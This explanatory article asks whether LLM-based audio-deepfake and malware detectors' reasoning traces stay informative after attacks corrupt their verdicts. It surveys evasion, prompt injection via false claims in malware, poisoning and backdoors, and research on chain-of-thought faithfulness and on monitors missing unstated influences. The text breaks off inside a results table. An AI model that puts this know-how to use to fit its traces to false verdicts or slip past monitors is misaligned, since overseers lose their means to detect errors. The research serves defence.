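# Whether a model's reasoning stays informative after an attack has corrupted its verdict

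## What it means for reasoning to outlast a wrong verdict

An audio deepfake detector is a program that classifies a recording as human or synthetic speech. Older detectors return a label and perhaps a score. Some newer ones, built on language models, also write out their reasoning. Suppose an attacker alters a cloned voice to fool one of these newer detectors. The detector writes that breathing is absent and that the pitch is flat, both common marks of synthetic speech, but then answers "real". A reader could still act on the two observations, which are correct even though the label is wrong.

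A model's written reasoning is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Its final label is the verdict, and a verdict that an attack has made wrong is a compromised verdict. A trace has diagnostic value if a reader can learn more from it about the true label, or about whether an attack occurred, than from the verdict alone. That value depends on how often attacks leave revealing text in the trace and how often the same text appears when nothing is wrong.

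### How a detector comes to write its reasons

A conventional classifier converts a recording into numbers, passes them through a trained network and outputs a score, which a threshold turns into "real" or "fake". Researchers can then compute a heat map showing which parts of the input influenced the score (post-hoc attribution), but the classifier produces no sentences.

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the input, the instructions and all the text so far. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models as showing their working as well as their eventual answer. The detectors attacked in *SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) are instructed to comment under six headings: prosody (tone and pitch), disfluency (pauses and filler words), speed, speaking style, liveliness (such as breathing) and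 recording quality. They then give a conclusion, with "fake" or "real" between dollar signs so that software can extract the label.

Because the label comes last, the earlier text can influence it but doesn't have to. For example, a model can describe robotic artifacts and still answer "real".

Malware analysis uses similar arrangements. In *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a selection of a program's functions, collects notes on them, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The verdict comes with a report that gives the supporting evidence, the program's capabilities, a short rationale and a recommended next step.

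Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tried a stricter design in which the model only states claims about a program's behaviour, and fixed rules outside the model compute the verdict from those claims. This guarantees that the verdict follows from the claims, whereas a reader has no such guarantee when the model writes both the reasons and the label. On 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, all six models Choi tested were more accurate when asked directly for a verdict. However, the stored claims let an analyst inspect what went into a verdict and change the rules without running the model again.

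### Three questions about the same text

People who ask whether a trace "still works" after an attack may be asking whether it points to the true label, whether it reveals that somebody tampered with the input, or whether it reveals that the verdict is unreliable. The invented traces below all accompany wrong verdicts, but they differ in which of these things they reveal.

| Trace and verdict | True label | Tampering | Unreliable verdict |
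|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice: "No breathing, flat pitch." Verdict: real | Points to fake | No sign | Yes, the reasons contradict the label |
| Cloned voice: "A hiss starts abruptly and the tempo jumps." Verdict: real | Unclear, since people edit genuine recordings too | Yes | Only if the reader knows that such edits mislead the detector |
| Cloned voice: "The clip is very short and the cues conflict." Verdict: real | Unclear | No sign | Yes |
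| Malicious program: "It records keystrokes and uploads them, as support software does." Verdict: benign | Points to malicious, for an expert | No sign | No sign in the argument itself |

The answers overlap. When there are only two labels, a reader who is certain of the true label also knows whether the verdict is right. But that certainty often comes from the reader's own knowledge. The keystroke trace contains a coherent argument for its verdict, so an automatic check for contradictions would pass it. Only someone who knows how support software normally behaves would object.

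Tampering is also distinct from a wrong verdict, because attacks often fail. When one does, an alarm that responds to signs of interference will go off even though the verdict is correct. A bad telephone line may also set it off.

Even the opening case is ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues print two of their training traces, one for a fake recording and one for a real one. The trace for the fake recording describes flat delivery and the absence of breathing as signs of a synthesiser. The trace for the real recording also mentions a lack of pitch variation and "liveliness", but describes both as typical of a person in a neutral mood. So a remark about flat pitch is evidence of a fake only to the extent that the model makes such remarks more often about fakes than about real voices, and someone has to measure how often it does so for each.

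### Where an attack can act

The US standards agency NIST catalogues attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Several of its categories apply to detectors, and these attacks enter through the signal, the text or claims inside the input, or the model's weights.

An attack on the signal, which NIST calls evasion, changes the recording, image or file that the detector examines. For audio, an attacker may add background noise or an echo, or stretch the timing. An attacker who controls the script can also replace some words with synonyms and synthesise the speech again. The detector produces both its trace and its verdict from the altered recording, so any valid evidence in the trace must come from what the alteration left unchanged.

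Other attacks, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, place text in material that the model will read. The text may be an instruction or a false statement that the model takes for evidence. Malware analysis is vulnerable because the malware's author wrote part of what the model reads. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports well-structured traces that end in the wrong verdict after such false claims. A reader can check a false claim if the trace repeats it, but may be persuaded of the wrong answer if the trace builds on the claim as established fact.

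The third place is the model itself, which an attacker can alter by poisoning the training data or changing the weights. This can change how the model behaves on every input, or install a backdoor that leaves its behaviour normal until the input contains a particular trigger. The same weights generate the trace and the verdict, so an attacker with this much access could in principle train the model to give reasons that fit the false label. Evidence that traces stay informative when somebody adds noise to a recording therefore does not carry over to a model that an attacker has altered.

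### Silent failure and the cost of an alarm

When a fake fools a label-only detector, the output is the same "real" label that a genuine recording gets, with nothing else to suggest an error. Nguyen and colleagues argue that in forensic audio a bare label also increasingly falls short of what courts and regulators expect, citing the amended US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. But they also warn that a coherent explanation can make a wrong decision appear justified.

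In malware triage, the first sorting of unknown programs, the two kinds of error have very different consequences. Sava and colleagues point out that malware cleared as benign leaves the analysts' queue, so the mistake will probably go unnoticed. A harmless program sent on for closer analysis wastes some of the analysts' time, but they can still correct the error. This is why the system includes the verdict "suspicious". The same reasoning supports using a trace as an alarm, since a person could review a file with a strange trace before anybody acts on the label.

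An alarm's usefulness depends on its recall, precision and specificity. Recall is the share of the cases of interest that it flags, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. The best model in the comparison by Sava and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65% of 300 malicious programs as malicious and wrongly flagged 4% of 300 harmless ones. That is 195 correct alarms and 12 false ones, which gives a recall of 65%, a precision of about 94% and a specificity of 96%.

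The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. Here F1 is about 0.77. A detector that flagged every file in the same test, without distinguishing between them, would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67.

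That last figure depends on the base rate, which is the share of files that are malware. Half the programs in this test were malware, but Sava and colleagues note that most files reaching a real security team are harmless. Recall is measured only on malicious files and specificity only on harmless ones, so a change in the mix alone doesn't affect either. Precision falls as malware becomes rarer, and F1 falls with it. If one file in a hundred were malware, the same model would have a precision of about 14%.

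### Faithful to the model, or useful to a reader

Much of the research on reasoning traces concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what determined the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a demanding standard for it: the model's internal activity must encode the content of a reasoning step, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. Monitorability is instead about whether a given monitor, human or automatic, can detect a behaviour from the trace or the response. The monitor must do so more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases it has not seen before.

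Neither property is the same as agreement between trace and verdict, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats as a separate property. In the opening case, the trace contradicts the verdict, but comparing the two texts does not show what happened inside the model.

Researchers disagree about how faithful reasoning traces are. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that traces frequently diverge from the model's real decision process, and found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems nevertheless treat them as a way to make a model interpretable. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds that some of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, meaning that the trace leaves out a factor. Faithfulness also depends on which text one examines. Some models produce a long thinking text and then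 a separate visible answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that the thinking text often mentions an influence that the answer omits.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer, and tested whether a second model could tell from the trace that they had used the clue. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives two made-up traces for the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". One claims that the multiplication came to the model in a dream, and then carries out the sum. The other credits the answer, 23, to divine inspiration. Both misreport where the answer came from, but a reader who sees such an explanation for the solution to a very hard problem has good reason to suspect a clue.

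METR gave its detector the problem, the reasoning trace and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model used the clue, with a specificity of 96.2%. It did about as well on clues so simple that the models didn't need to reason about them in writing.

Faithful reasoning does not guarantee a successful monitor either. Li and colleagues studied a model that analyses code for security flaws. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence, though far from proof, that the stated reasoning contributed to the answer. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning trace and the correct answer. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always choosing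 the most common grade would have matched it 53% of the time.

In their other experiment, the researchers told a model that an expert favoured a wrong option, and a monitor had to work out whether the model had given in. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule that looked only at the final answer, so the trace added no diagnostic value beyond the answer. A claim that reasoning helps with a compromised verdict therefore requires a monitor that reads the reasoning to outperform one that sees only the verdict.

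METR's result also may not apply directly to detectors. METR prompted its models so that they used the clues reliably, then tested for a hidden shortcut, but a compromised detector may have simply misjudged the recording without taking a shortcut. METR's strongest findings on faithfulness concern clues that the models could not work out without written reasoning. Audio detection seems different, since two of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested correctly labelled about 99.9% of unaltered recordings without any written reasoning.

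## Theory and causal tests: does the trace drive the verdict or follow it?

A detector that can label recordings correctly without writing out its reasoning may not rely on that reasoning when it does write it. If the verdict does depend on the reasoning, an attack must change the reasoning to change the verdict. Otherwise, the attack can succeed regardless of what the trace contains.

### Three causal arrangements

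In the first arrangement, the model computes the verdict from the trace. It writes that breathing is absent, infers that the voice is synthetic, and so answers "fake". To make it answer "real", an attack has to alter the trace, for example so that the model reports natural breaths between phrases. The altered trace will support the wrong verdict, but it will contain a false observation or a bad inference. A reader could find the error by checking the trace against the recording, but would find little by looking for contradictions between the trace and the label.

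In the second, the model settles on a verdict early and writes the trace to fit it. The attack only has to change that early verdict. The model then argues for the wrong verdict and may invent observations to support it. It may also fit the trace to the verdict imperfectly, reporting what it detected but still giving the verdict it had already settled on, which would leave a visible contradiction.

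In the third case, the trace and the verdict both come from the same corrupted representation of the input. An audio model converts sound into an internal representation, then uses it to produce both. If the attack has erased every sign of synthesis from the representation, the model will describe an ordinary human voice. If the attack has only weakened those signs enough to change the verdict, some of them may still appear in the trace. The trace may also mention side effects of the attack, such as an added hiss.

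| Arrangement | If someone replaces the trace | Likely text beside a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict computed from the trace | The verdict often changes | A consistent argument with a false step |
| Verdict settled first | The verdict stays the same | Invented support, or correct observations that the model ignores |
| Shared corrupted perception | The verdict stays the same | The same error as in the verdict, perhaps with leftover evidence |

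Replacing the trace can therefore distinguish the first arrangement from the other two, but it can't distinguish those two from each other.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) uses similar categories. In a "causal chain", the reasoning fully determines the answer. In a "common cause", the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, with no causal link between them. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) use the same types in *Correlation or Causation* and add that a real model is most likely a mixture, partly reasoning and partly explaining.

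### How much the trace adds to the verdict

Let A record whether an attack took place, V the verdict and R the reasoning trace. The conditional mutual information I(A;R|V) measures how much a reader who already has the verdict learns about the attack, on average, by reading the trace as well:

I(A;R|V) = H(A|V) − H(A|V,R)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the reader's uncertainty about the attack given the verdict alone, and the second is what remains after reading the trace. The trace adds diagnostic information about the attack to the verdict only if the difference is above zero. For the true label Y, the corresponding condition is that I(Y;R|V) is above zero, and a trace can meet one condition but fail the other.

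In an invented example, 10% of the recordings that a detector calls "real" come from an attacker. The model mentions an abrupt hiss in 40% of the attacked recordings and 5% of the others. When the remark appears, the probability of an attack rises from 10% to about 47%, and when it is absent, the probability falls to about 7%. On average, knowing whether the trace contains the remark reduces uncertainty about an attack by about 0.065 bits, from an initial 0.47 bits.

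In the extreme form of the second arrangement, the trace depends only on the verdict. Suppose the model has one stock explanation for "real" and another for "fake". The explanation then adds no information to the verdict, so I(A;R|V) and I(Y;R|V) are both zero. This holds even if the wording varies randomly, as long as only the verdict affects which wordings are likely. An explanation can therefore be fluent, specific and entirely consistent without helping to detect an attack beyond what the verdict shows.

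In the opposite case, the model writes the trace independently of the verdict. The trace then duplicates nothing in the verdict, so I(A;R|V) is at least as large as I(A;R), the information that the trace alone carries about the attack. But if the model writes random remarks unrelated to the recording, I(A;R|V) is again zero. To be informative, the trace must also depend on the input in some way that attacks affect.

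The first arrangement falls between these extremes. If the trace fully determines the verdict, the information in the trace splits exactly into two parts:

I(A;R) = I(A;V) + I(A;R|V)

The first part can be learned from the verdict alone. The second, the diagnostic value the trace adds, can be zero even when the trace caused the verdict, if the text from a successful attack looks just like the text from a genuine recording.

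The definition adapts the work of Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They measure the information a trace adds to the prompt about a feature of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. They prove that a monitor can gain accuracy only if this information is positive, and that the gain is at most the square root of twice the information, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The definition here uses the information a trace adds to the verdict about a fact of the input, and the same bound holds.

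The bound gives only the maximum possible gain in accuracy. In the hiss example it allows a gain of about 30 percentage points, but the actual gain is zero, because "no attack" remains the better guess even when the chance of an attack is 47%. The remark is still useful for deciding which files to check first, since nearly half of the flagged recordings would be attacks. Anwar and colleagues also note that a real monitor can fail to use the information it has, either because it misinterprets the model's reasoning or because it doesn't recognise the property it is meant to detect.

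### What happens when researchers edit the reasoning

Fu and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with random reasoning chains and measured how far accuracy fell. GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication dropped from 81.6% to 4.0%, so its answers there depended heavily on the written reasoning. Its accuracy barely changed on addition (99.8% to 99.4%) or on LogiQA, a set of logic questions (68.8% to 68.3%), so it apparently ignored the reasoning on those tasks.

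DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, depended on its written steps more consistently. Replacing those steps with random ones cut its accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%. But R1 writes a long thinking text and then a shorter explanation, and the drop came from replacing the explanation. Replacing only the thinking text lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task. An analyst reading such a model's thinking text may be reading something that the final answer no longer depends on.

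Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the role of the trace changes with task difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it explicitly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The last outcome shows that the model's answer depended on the trace.

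Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 22.3% on MMLU (knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The kind of error explained little of this difference. Changing a number misled the model in 3.9% of cases on the school problems and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Even within MMLU, where every question has four options, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation.

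Difficulty here is relative to the model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed the errors more often on each. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output followed them much less often than Llama did. Its rate was 16.8% even on BIG-Bench Hard and did not rise steadily with difficulty.

The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Human annotators who checked a random sample put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, because the scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. Their figures for MMLU and the school problems were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three is unchanged. The experiment also starts only from correct answers, so it tests whether an inserted mistake can corrupt a good verdict. This is more like a planted false claim in a malware sample than noise in a recording.

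### Looking for the answer before the model writes it

Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer partway through the trace. They compared the probes with a second language model that could read only the text so far. If a probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model has in some sense settled on an answer without writing it down.

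On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, this happened often. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave one answer at least 90% confidence from the first step to the last. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text reader improved together. The measured mismatch between their rates of improvement was 0.417 for R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

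They also counted the places where a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation. According to their abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. The difference is less dramatic for R1 on MMLU, with 0.020 per step where the probe was confident throughout and 0.045 elsewhere. Visible hesitation is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, though confident responses contain it too. If this carries over to detectors, an attack that leaves the model undecided might show up as hesitation, while one that makes it confidently wrong might not.

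In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed nine models step by step through seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it already assigned to the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

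The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five types. The largest, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", in which the internal signal barely changes while the model keeps writing what looks like deliberation. "Confabulated" refers here to timing, and such a step may still be true. This type's share ranged from 37.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 75.4% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Because one step can count under several types, the 58.0% is a share of recorded events, not of all reasoning steps or traces.

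To find out whether the models used these steps, the researchers took 1,733 cases in which confabulated steps were the only type of mismatch and replaced one such step in each with text of the same length from another case. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.78). Replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered accuracy by about two points. The result varied by task. On PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the models evidently did use some of this text.

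This supports the second arrangement for part of a typical trace, but it is weaker evidence about compromised verdicts than the headline figure suggests, because the internal signal tracks only the correct answer. If an attack made a detector settle early on a wrong label, this method would not detect that. The results from Li, Yang and colleagues also complicate the idea that harder problems produce more revealing traces. In their data, written reasoning improved accuracy most where the timing of the text matched the internal signal least, although one set of planning problems accounted for much of that pattern.

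### Forcing a wrong answer from inside

The closest laboratory counterpart to a compromised verdict is in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which gave five small models yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A probe that read a model's state just before the model began to write could usually predict the final answer. On three of the four tasks, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 for almost every model. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.) On the fourth, logical deduction, AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, and most of the models clearly benefited from writing out their reasoning.

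The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards the wrong answer while it wrote, and used a language model to classify the resulting traces. In some, the model invented a false premise to support the wrong answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Others had both faults, and these became more common as the push grew stronger.

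In detection, true premises with a contrary answer would be "No breathing, flat pitch" followed by "real", which a reader can catch from the text alone. An invented premise would be a report of breathing where there is none, which a reader could catch only by listening to the recording. So when something other than the written reasoning determines the verdict, the trace sometimes exposes the error and sometimes doesn't.

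This result may not carry over to attacks, for two reasons. The researchers pushed the model at every word, including the final answer, so they may have changed the label directly without changing an earlier belief. Also, an attacker who can only alter a recording doesn't have this kind of access to the model. The experiment also worked much less well on the one reasoning model they tried, whose answers rarely flipped.

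The same study shows that a flawed trace may change a model's answer even when the model can answer without a trace. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers changed for every model on one task, spotting anachronisms. A detector whose verdicts don't normally depend on its reasoning might therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who can insert a false statement into that reasoning.

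### Two readings of the evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, treats traces as a useful but fragile source of information. It distinguishes two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning, necessity and propensity. Necessity arises because, within a single step of text generation, information in a transformer (the standard design for language models) flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory. Propensity is the model's tendency to think aloud even when it doesn't have to.

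They consider propensity the less robust of the two. Training that rewards reasoning for being short or looking acceptable could weaken it, and new designs might let models reason at length without words. They write that when a model doesn't need to think aloud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but finding none is not strong evidence that nothing is wrong. Later experiments suggest that training can make reasoning more or less revealing. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can become less revealing even when nobody trains against the trace, and that rewarding a closer link between trace and output helps to prevent this. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) cut the text that models write after settling on an answer by 11% to 100%, depending on the task and model.

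Monitoring can also fail when a model needs its trace. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues argued that monitoring had failed mainly where models did not need their traces. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with hard classification problems, including diagnosing thyroid disease from patient records. They removed one fact from a record, sampled a thousand traces with it and a thousand without, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. If the rate is 50% with the fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct answers given with the fact must have depended on it.

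They then kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. In these, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and a second clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a reason. A follow-up test indicated that most of the influence had passed through the reasoning process, even though the text didn't acknowledge it. The experiments covered only harmless influences and models of up to 31 billion parameters, but they show that a trace can be essential to an answer without revealing an important cause of it. By analogy, background noise could steer a detector's whole commentary without being mentioned in it.

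METR's clue experiments support a more hopeful reading, because a monitor could detect the use of a clue almost every time without a faithful account of the model's thinking. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* adds that monitoring detects reasoning more reliably when the reasoning is more complex, which agrees with the argument from necessity. A monitor needs text that differs between the cases it has to separate, and the conditional-information test requires the same thing.

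On this view, editing studies can't show that a trace is useless. Jia and Mu's experiment supports the claim that on easy tasks the trace has little effect on the answer, but not their conclusion that it carries no signal for a monitor. A model could reach its answer first and still write down observations that separate attacked recordings from genuine ones. Jia and Mu also warn that on hard tasks the model follows a bad step to its conclusion before a monitor can intervene. That is a serious problem for an AI agent that acts at once, but less so for a forensic analyst, who can read the whole trace before anyone relies on the label.

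### Why detection may be an unfavourable case

Recognising a synthetic voice may need little written reasoning. As noted earlier, two audio models did almost perfectly on unaltered recordings without it, and a judgement about breathing or pitch does not obviously require a long chain of dependent steps. In the experiments above, models often settled quick judgements of this kind early, and on easy tasks they mostly ignored errors in their reasoning. It is therefore plausible that an audio detector's trace more often follows the verdict, or reflects the same corrupted perception, than drives it.

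This is an inference, because the editing and probing studies used written questions and none tested an audio deepfake detector. An attack may also make an easy recording hard, and the model might then rely on its written reasoning more than it does on clean recordings. Malware analysis could also differ, since an analyst may have to follow data through several functions before a program's purpose is clear.

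Researchers could test directly whether the trace drives the verdict by replacing a detector's comments on breathing, pitch and recording quality with comments from another recording and counting how often the label changes. To measure the trace's diagnostic value, they would also have to compare traces from attacked and unattacked recordings that received the same label.

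## Audio deepfakes: does the reasoning contradict the wrong verdict?

In *SARA*, Nguyen and colleagues attacked five audio language models and compared the reasons the models wrote with their verdicts. They conclude that the reasons keep diagnostic value after an attack has corrupted the verdict. Their tables support this for some models, but also show that much of the mismatch between reasons and verdicts existed before the attacks.

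The five models are Audio Flamingo 3 (Nvidia), Qwen2-Audio (Alibaba), Phi-4-multimodal (Microsoft), Gemma 3n (Google) and Granite Speech (IBM). The researchers tuned them on ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark of human and synthetic speech, and ran each model in two modes. In one mode the model gives only a label, and in the other it first comments on six aspects of the speech.

### Where the six aspects come from

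The six aspects come from *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 1,212 people each listened to 20 clips and judged whether each voice was human or computer-generated. They also wrote down what had affected each decision, giving 24,240 answers. Two raters sorted the answers into eight categories, and a third re-coded disputed ones until agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

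Prosody was the most common category, with 22% of the codes. Speaking style accounted for 18% and recording quality for 14%, while liveliness, disfluency and speed each had 5% or less. Nguyen and colleagues kept these six and dropped "human-like" and "robotic", which cover answers that give only a general impression. Those two made up about 35% of the codes, so the models have to give specific reasons where many people gave none.

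The categories list the cues listeners mentioned, which didn't always help them. Breathing convinced many listeners that a voice was human. When listeners cited liveliness for a fake clip, they were wrong more often than right. They did best when they cited disfluency, speed or recording quality. Some heard flaws in a fake but attributed them to a filter or a bad recording. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless treat missing breath as a strong sign of synthetic speech.

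Listeners' habits have also changed. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people leaned towards calling a voice human. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people and found that 68.7% were correct. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed since a similar study in 2021 (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Listeners did worst on fakes from commercial services (61.3% correct) and from systems built on language models (65.9%). Systems built on language models spread only after ASVspoof 2019, so the models in *SARA* learned from an older generation of fakes.

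### How the models learned to give reasons

ASVspoof supplies labels but no explanations, so the researchers had to generate some. According to the January 2026 version of the study, GPT-5 wrote several thousand starter traces. The researchers tuned Qwen2-Audio on these, had it write three new traces for each recording in the training set, and kept the most consistent. They repeated this until accuracy stopped improving, after three rounds, and ended up with 22,627 traces for fake recordings and 2,481 for real ones. According to the later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the starter traces instead, and the researchers annotated 100 seed examples by hand.

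This procedure favours Qwen2-Audio, because the other four models learned to imitate its way of explaining. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this in the January version and suggest it as one reason Qwen2-Audio's traces were the most consistent.

The two printed training traces interpret fluent speech in opposite ways, as they do flat pitch. It is "a significant red flag" in the fake voice and typical of a calm speaker in the real one. The trace for the fake voice links the observation under each of its six headings to a voice synthesiser. A model trained on such text effectively writes a small verdict under each heading, which makes a contradiction easy to see when several paragraphs attribute the voice to a synthesiser and the label is "real". But the small verdicts may reflect the label the model is likely to give more than anything it detected in the recording.

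### Measuring support and contradiction

To score the traces, the researchers tuned another language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether each of the six comments supports the verdict. On 100 traces that the researchers had labelled themselves, the tuned model reached an F1 score of 95.19%. It takes only text as input, so it can't check whether a comment is true of the recording.

Let S(r, v) be 1 if comment r supports verdict v, and 0 if it doesn't. Let V(X, q) be 1 if the model correctly answers question q about recording X, and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues then define three measures for each aspect of speech:

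Perception = average of V(X, q) over the test recordings and questions

Coherence = average of S(r, v) over all recordings

Dissonance = average of 1 − S(r, v) over the recordings with a wrong verdict

The shift in coherence or dissonance is the value on attacked recordings minus the value on the originals. The formula for dissonance counts every comment that fails to support a wrong verdict, so it can include noncommittal remarks as well as real contradictions.

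Suppose a model examines ten fake recordings and comments on prosody in each. Before the attack, it labels nine correctly. Its comment supports the verdict in eight of those nine cases and in the one wrong case, so coherence is 9/10, or 90%, and dissonance is 0/1, or 0%. After the attack, it gets five right and five wrong. Its comment supports four of the right verdicts and three of the wrong ones, so coherence is 7/10, or 70%, and dissonance is 2/5, or 40%. Coherence has fallen by 20 percentage points and dissonance has risen by 40.

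The clean figure for dissonance comes from a single recording. If the comment on that recording had contradicted the verdict, clean dissonance would have been 100% and the shift would have been −60 points. An accurate detector makes few errors on clean audio, so the clean figure in the real data also comes from few recordings.

Coherence and dissonance also overlap. If w is the share of wrong verdicts and C is the coherence among right verdicts, then:

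Coherence = (1 − w) × C + w × (1 − dissonance)

For the attacked recordings in the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Coherence can therefore fall just because errors become more common. Suppose a model's traces support 90% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. If errors rise from 10% to 50% of recordings, coherence falls from 84% to 60%, even though the traces contradict wrong verdicts at the same rate as before. The January version reports a correlation of −0.79 between coherence and dissonance and interprets it as a trade-off that constrains these models, but at least part of that correlation follows from how the two measures are defined.

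### Two families of attack

The acoustic attacks add background noise, change the timing, or change the volume and add fades or echo. The researchers chose the settings at random and didn't adapt them to the detector, so the effects are more like a poor phone connection or careless editing than a determined attempt to fool it. The researchers altered genuine recordings as well as fakes, so some of the resulting errors are human voices labelled "fake". In those cases, a reasoning trace that contradicts the verdict describes the speech as natural.

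The linguistic attacks reword the script before synthesis while preserving its meaning. An overlapping team introduced them a year earlier in *What You Read Isn’t What You Hear* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors that receive only audio and found that rewording could still change the verdict. One commercial detector's accuracy on speech from OpenAI's synthesiser fell from 95% to 32%. For open-source detectors, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to about 95%, depending on the detector, the synthesiser and the voice. The training data may be partly responsible. In ASVspoof 2019, the scripts of the fake recordings are measurably more complex than those of the genuine ones, so a detector can learn to associate certain wording with fakes.

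In that earlier work, an attack succeeded if the detector had correctly labelled a clip "fake" and then labelled the reworded version "real". Every clip is synthetic, so a wrong verdict is always "real". The linguistic attacks search for wording that the particular detector gets wrong, which the acoustic attacks don't do. A higher success rate for linguistic attacks may therefore reflect this search as much as any greater weakness to rewording.

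### What the attacks did to verdicts and coherence

Writing out reasons had mixed effects even on clean recordings. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 97.0% for Audio Flamingo 3 and barely changed for Qwen2-Audio, but fell by an average of about three percentage points for Phi-4, Gemma and Granite (p = 0.069). Most of the decline was on genuine speech. The F1 score for real recordings fell by 17.6 points for Gemma and 21 points for Granite, because these models more often called a human voice fake.

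Averaged over the five models in reasoning mode, acoustic attacks succeeded 47.38% of the time and lowered coherence by 14.20 points. Linguistic attacks succeeded more often (61.73%) but lowered coherence by only 3.91 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that acoustic attacks cause internal conflict, while linguistic attacks cause errors without leaving a detectable statistical sign in the trace.

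Results for linguistic attacks differ greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. The table covers the four models that appear in both versions of the study. It averages acoustic results over the kinds of attack and linguistic results over the four synthetic voices used.

| Model | Acoustic success | Coherence shift | Linguistic success | Coherence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
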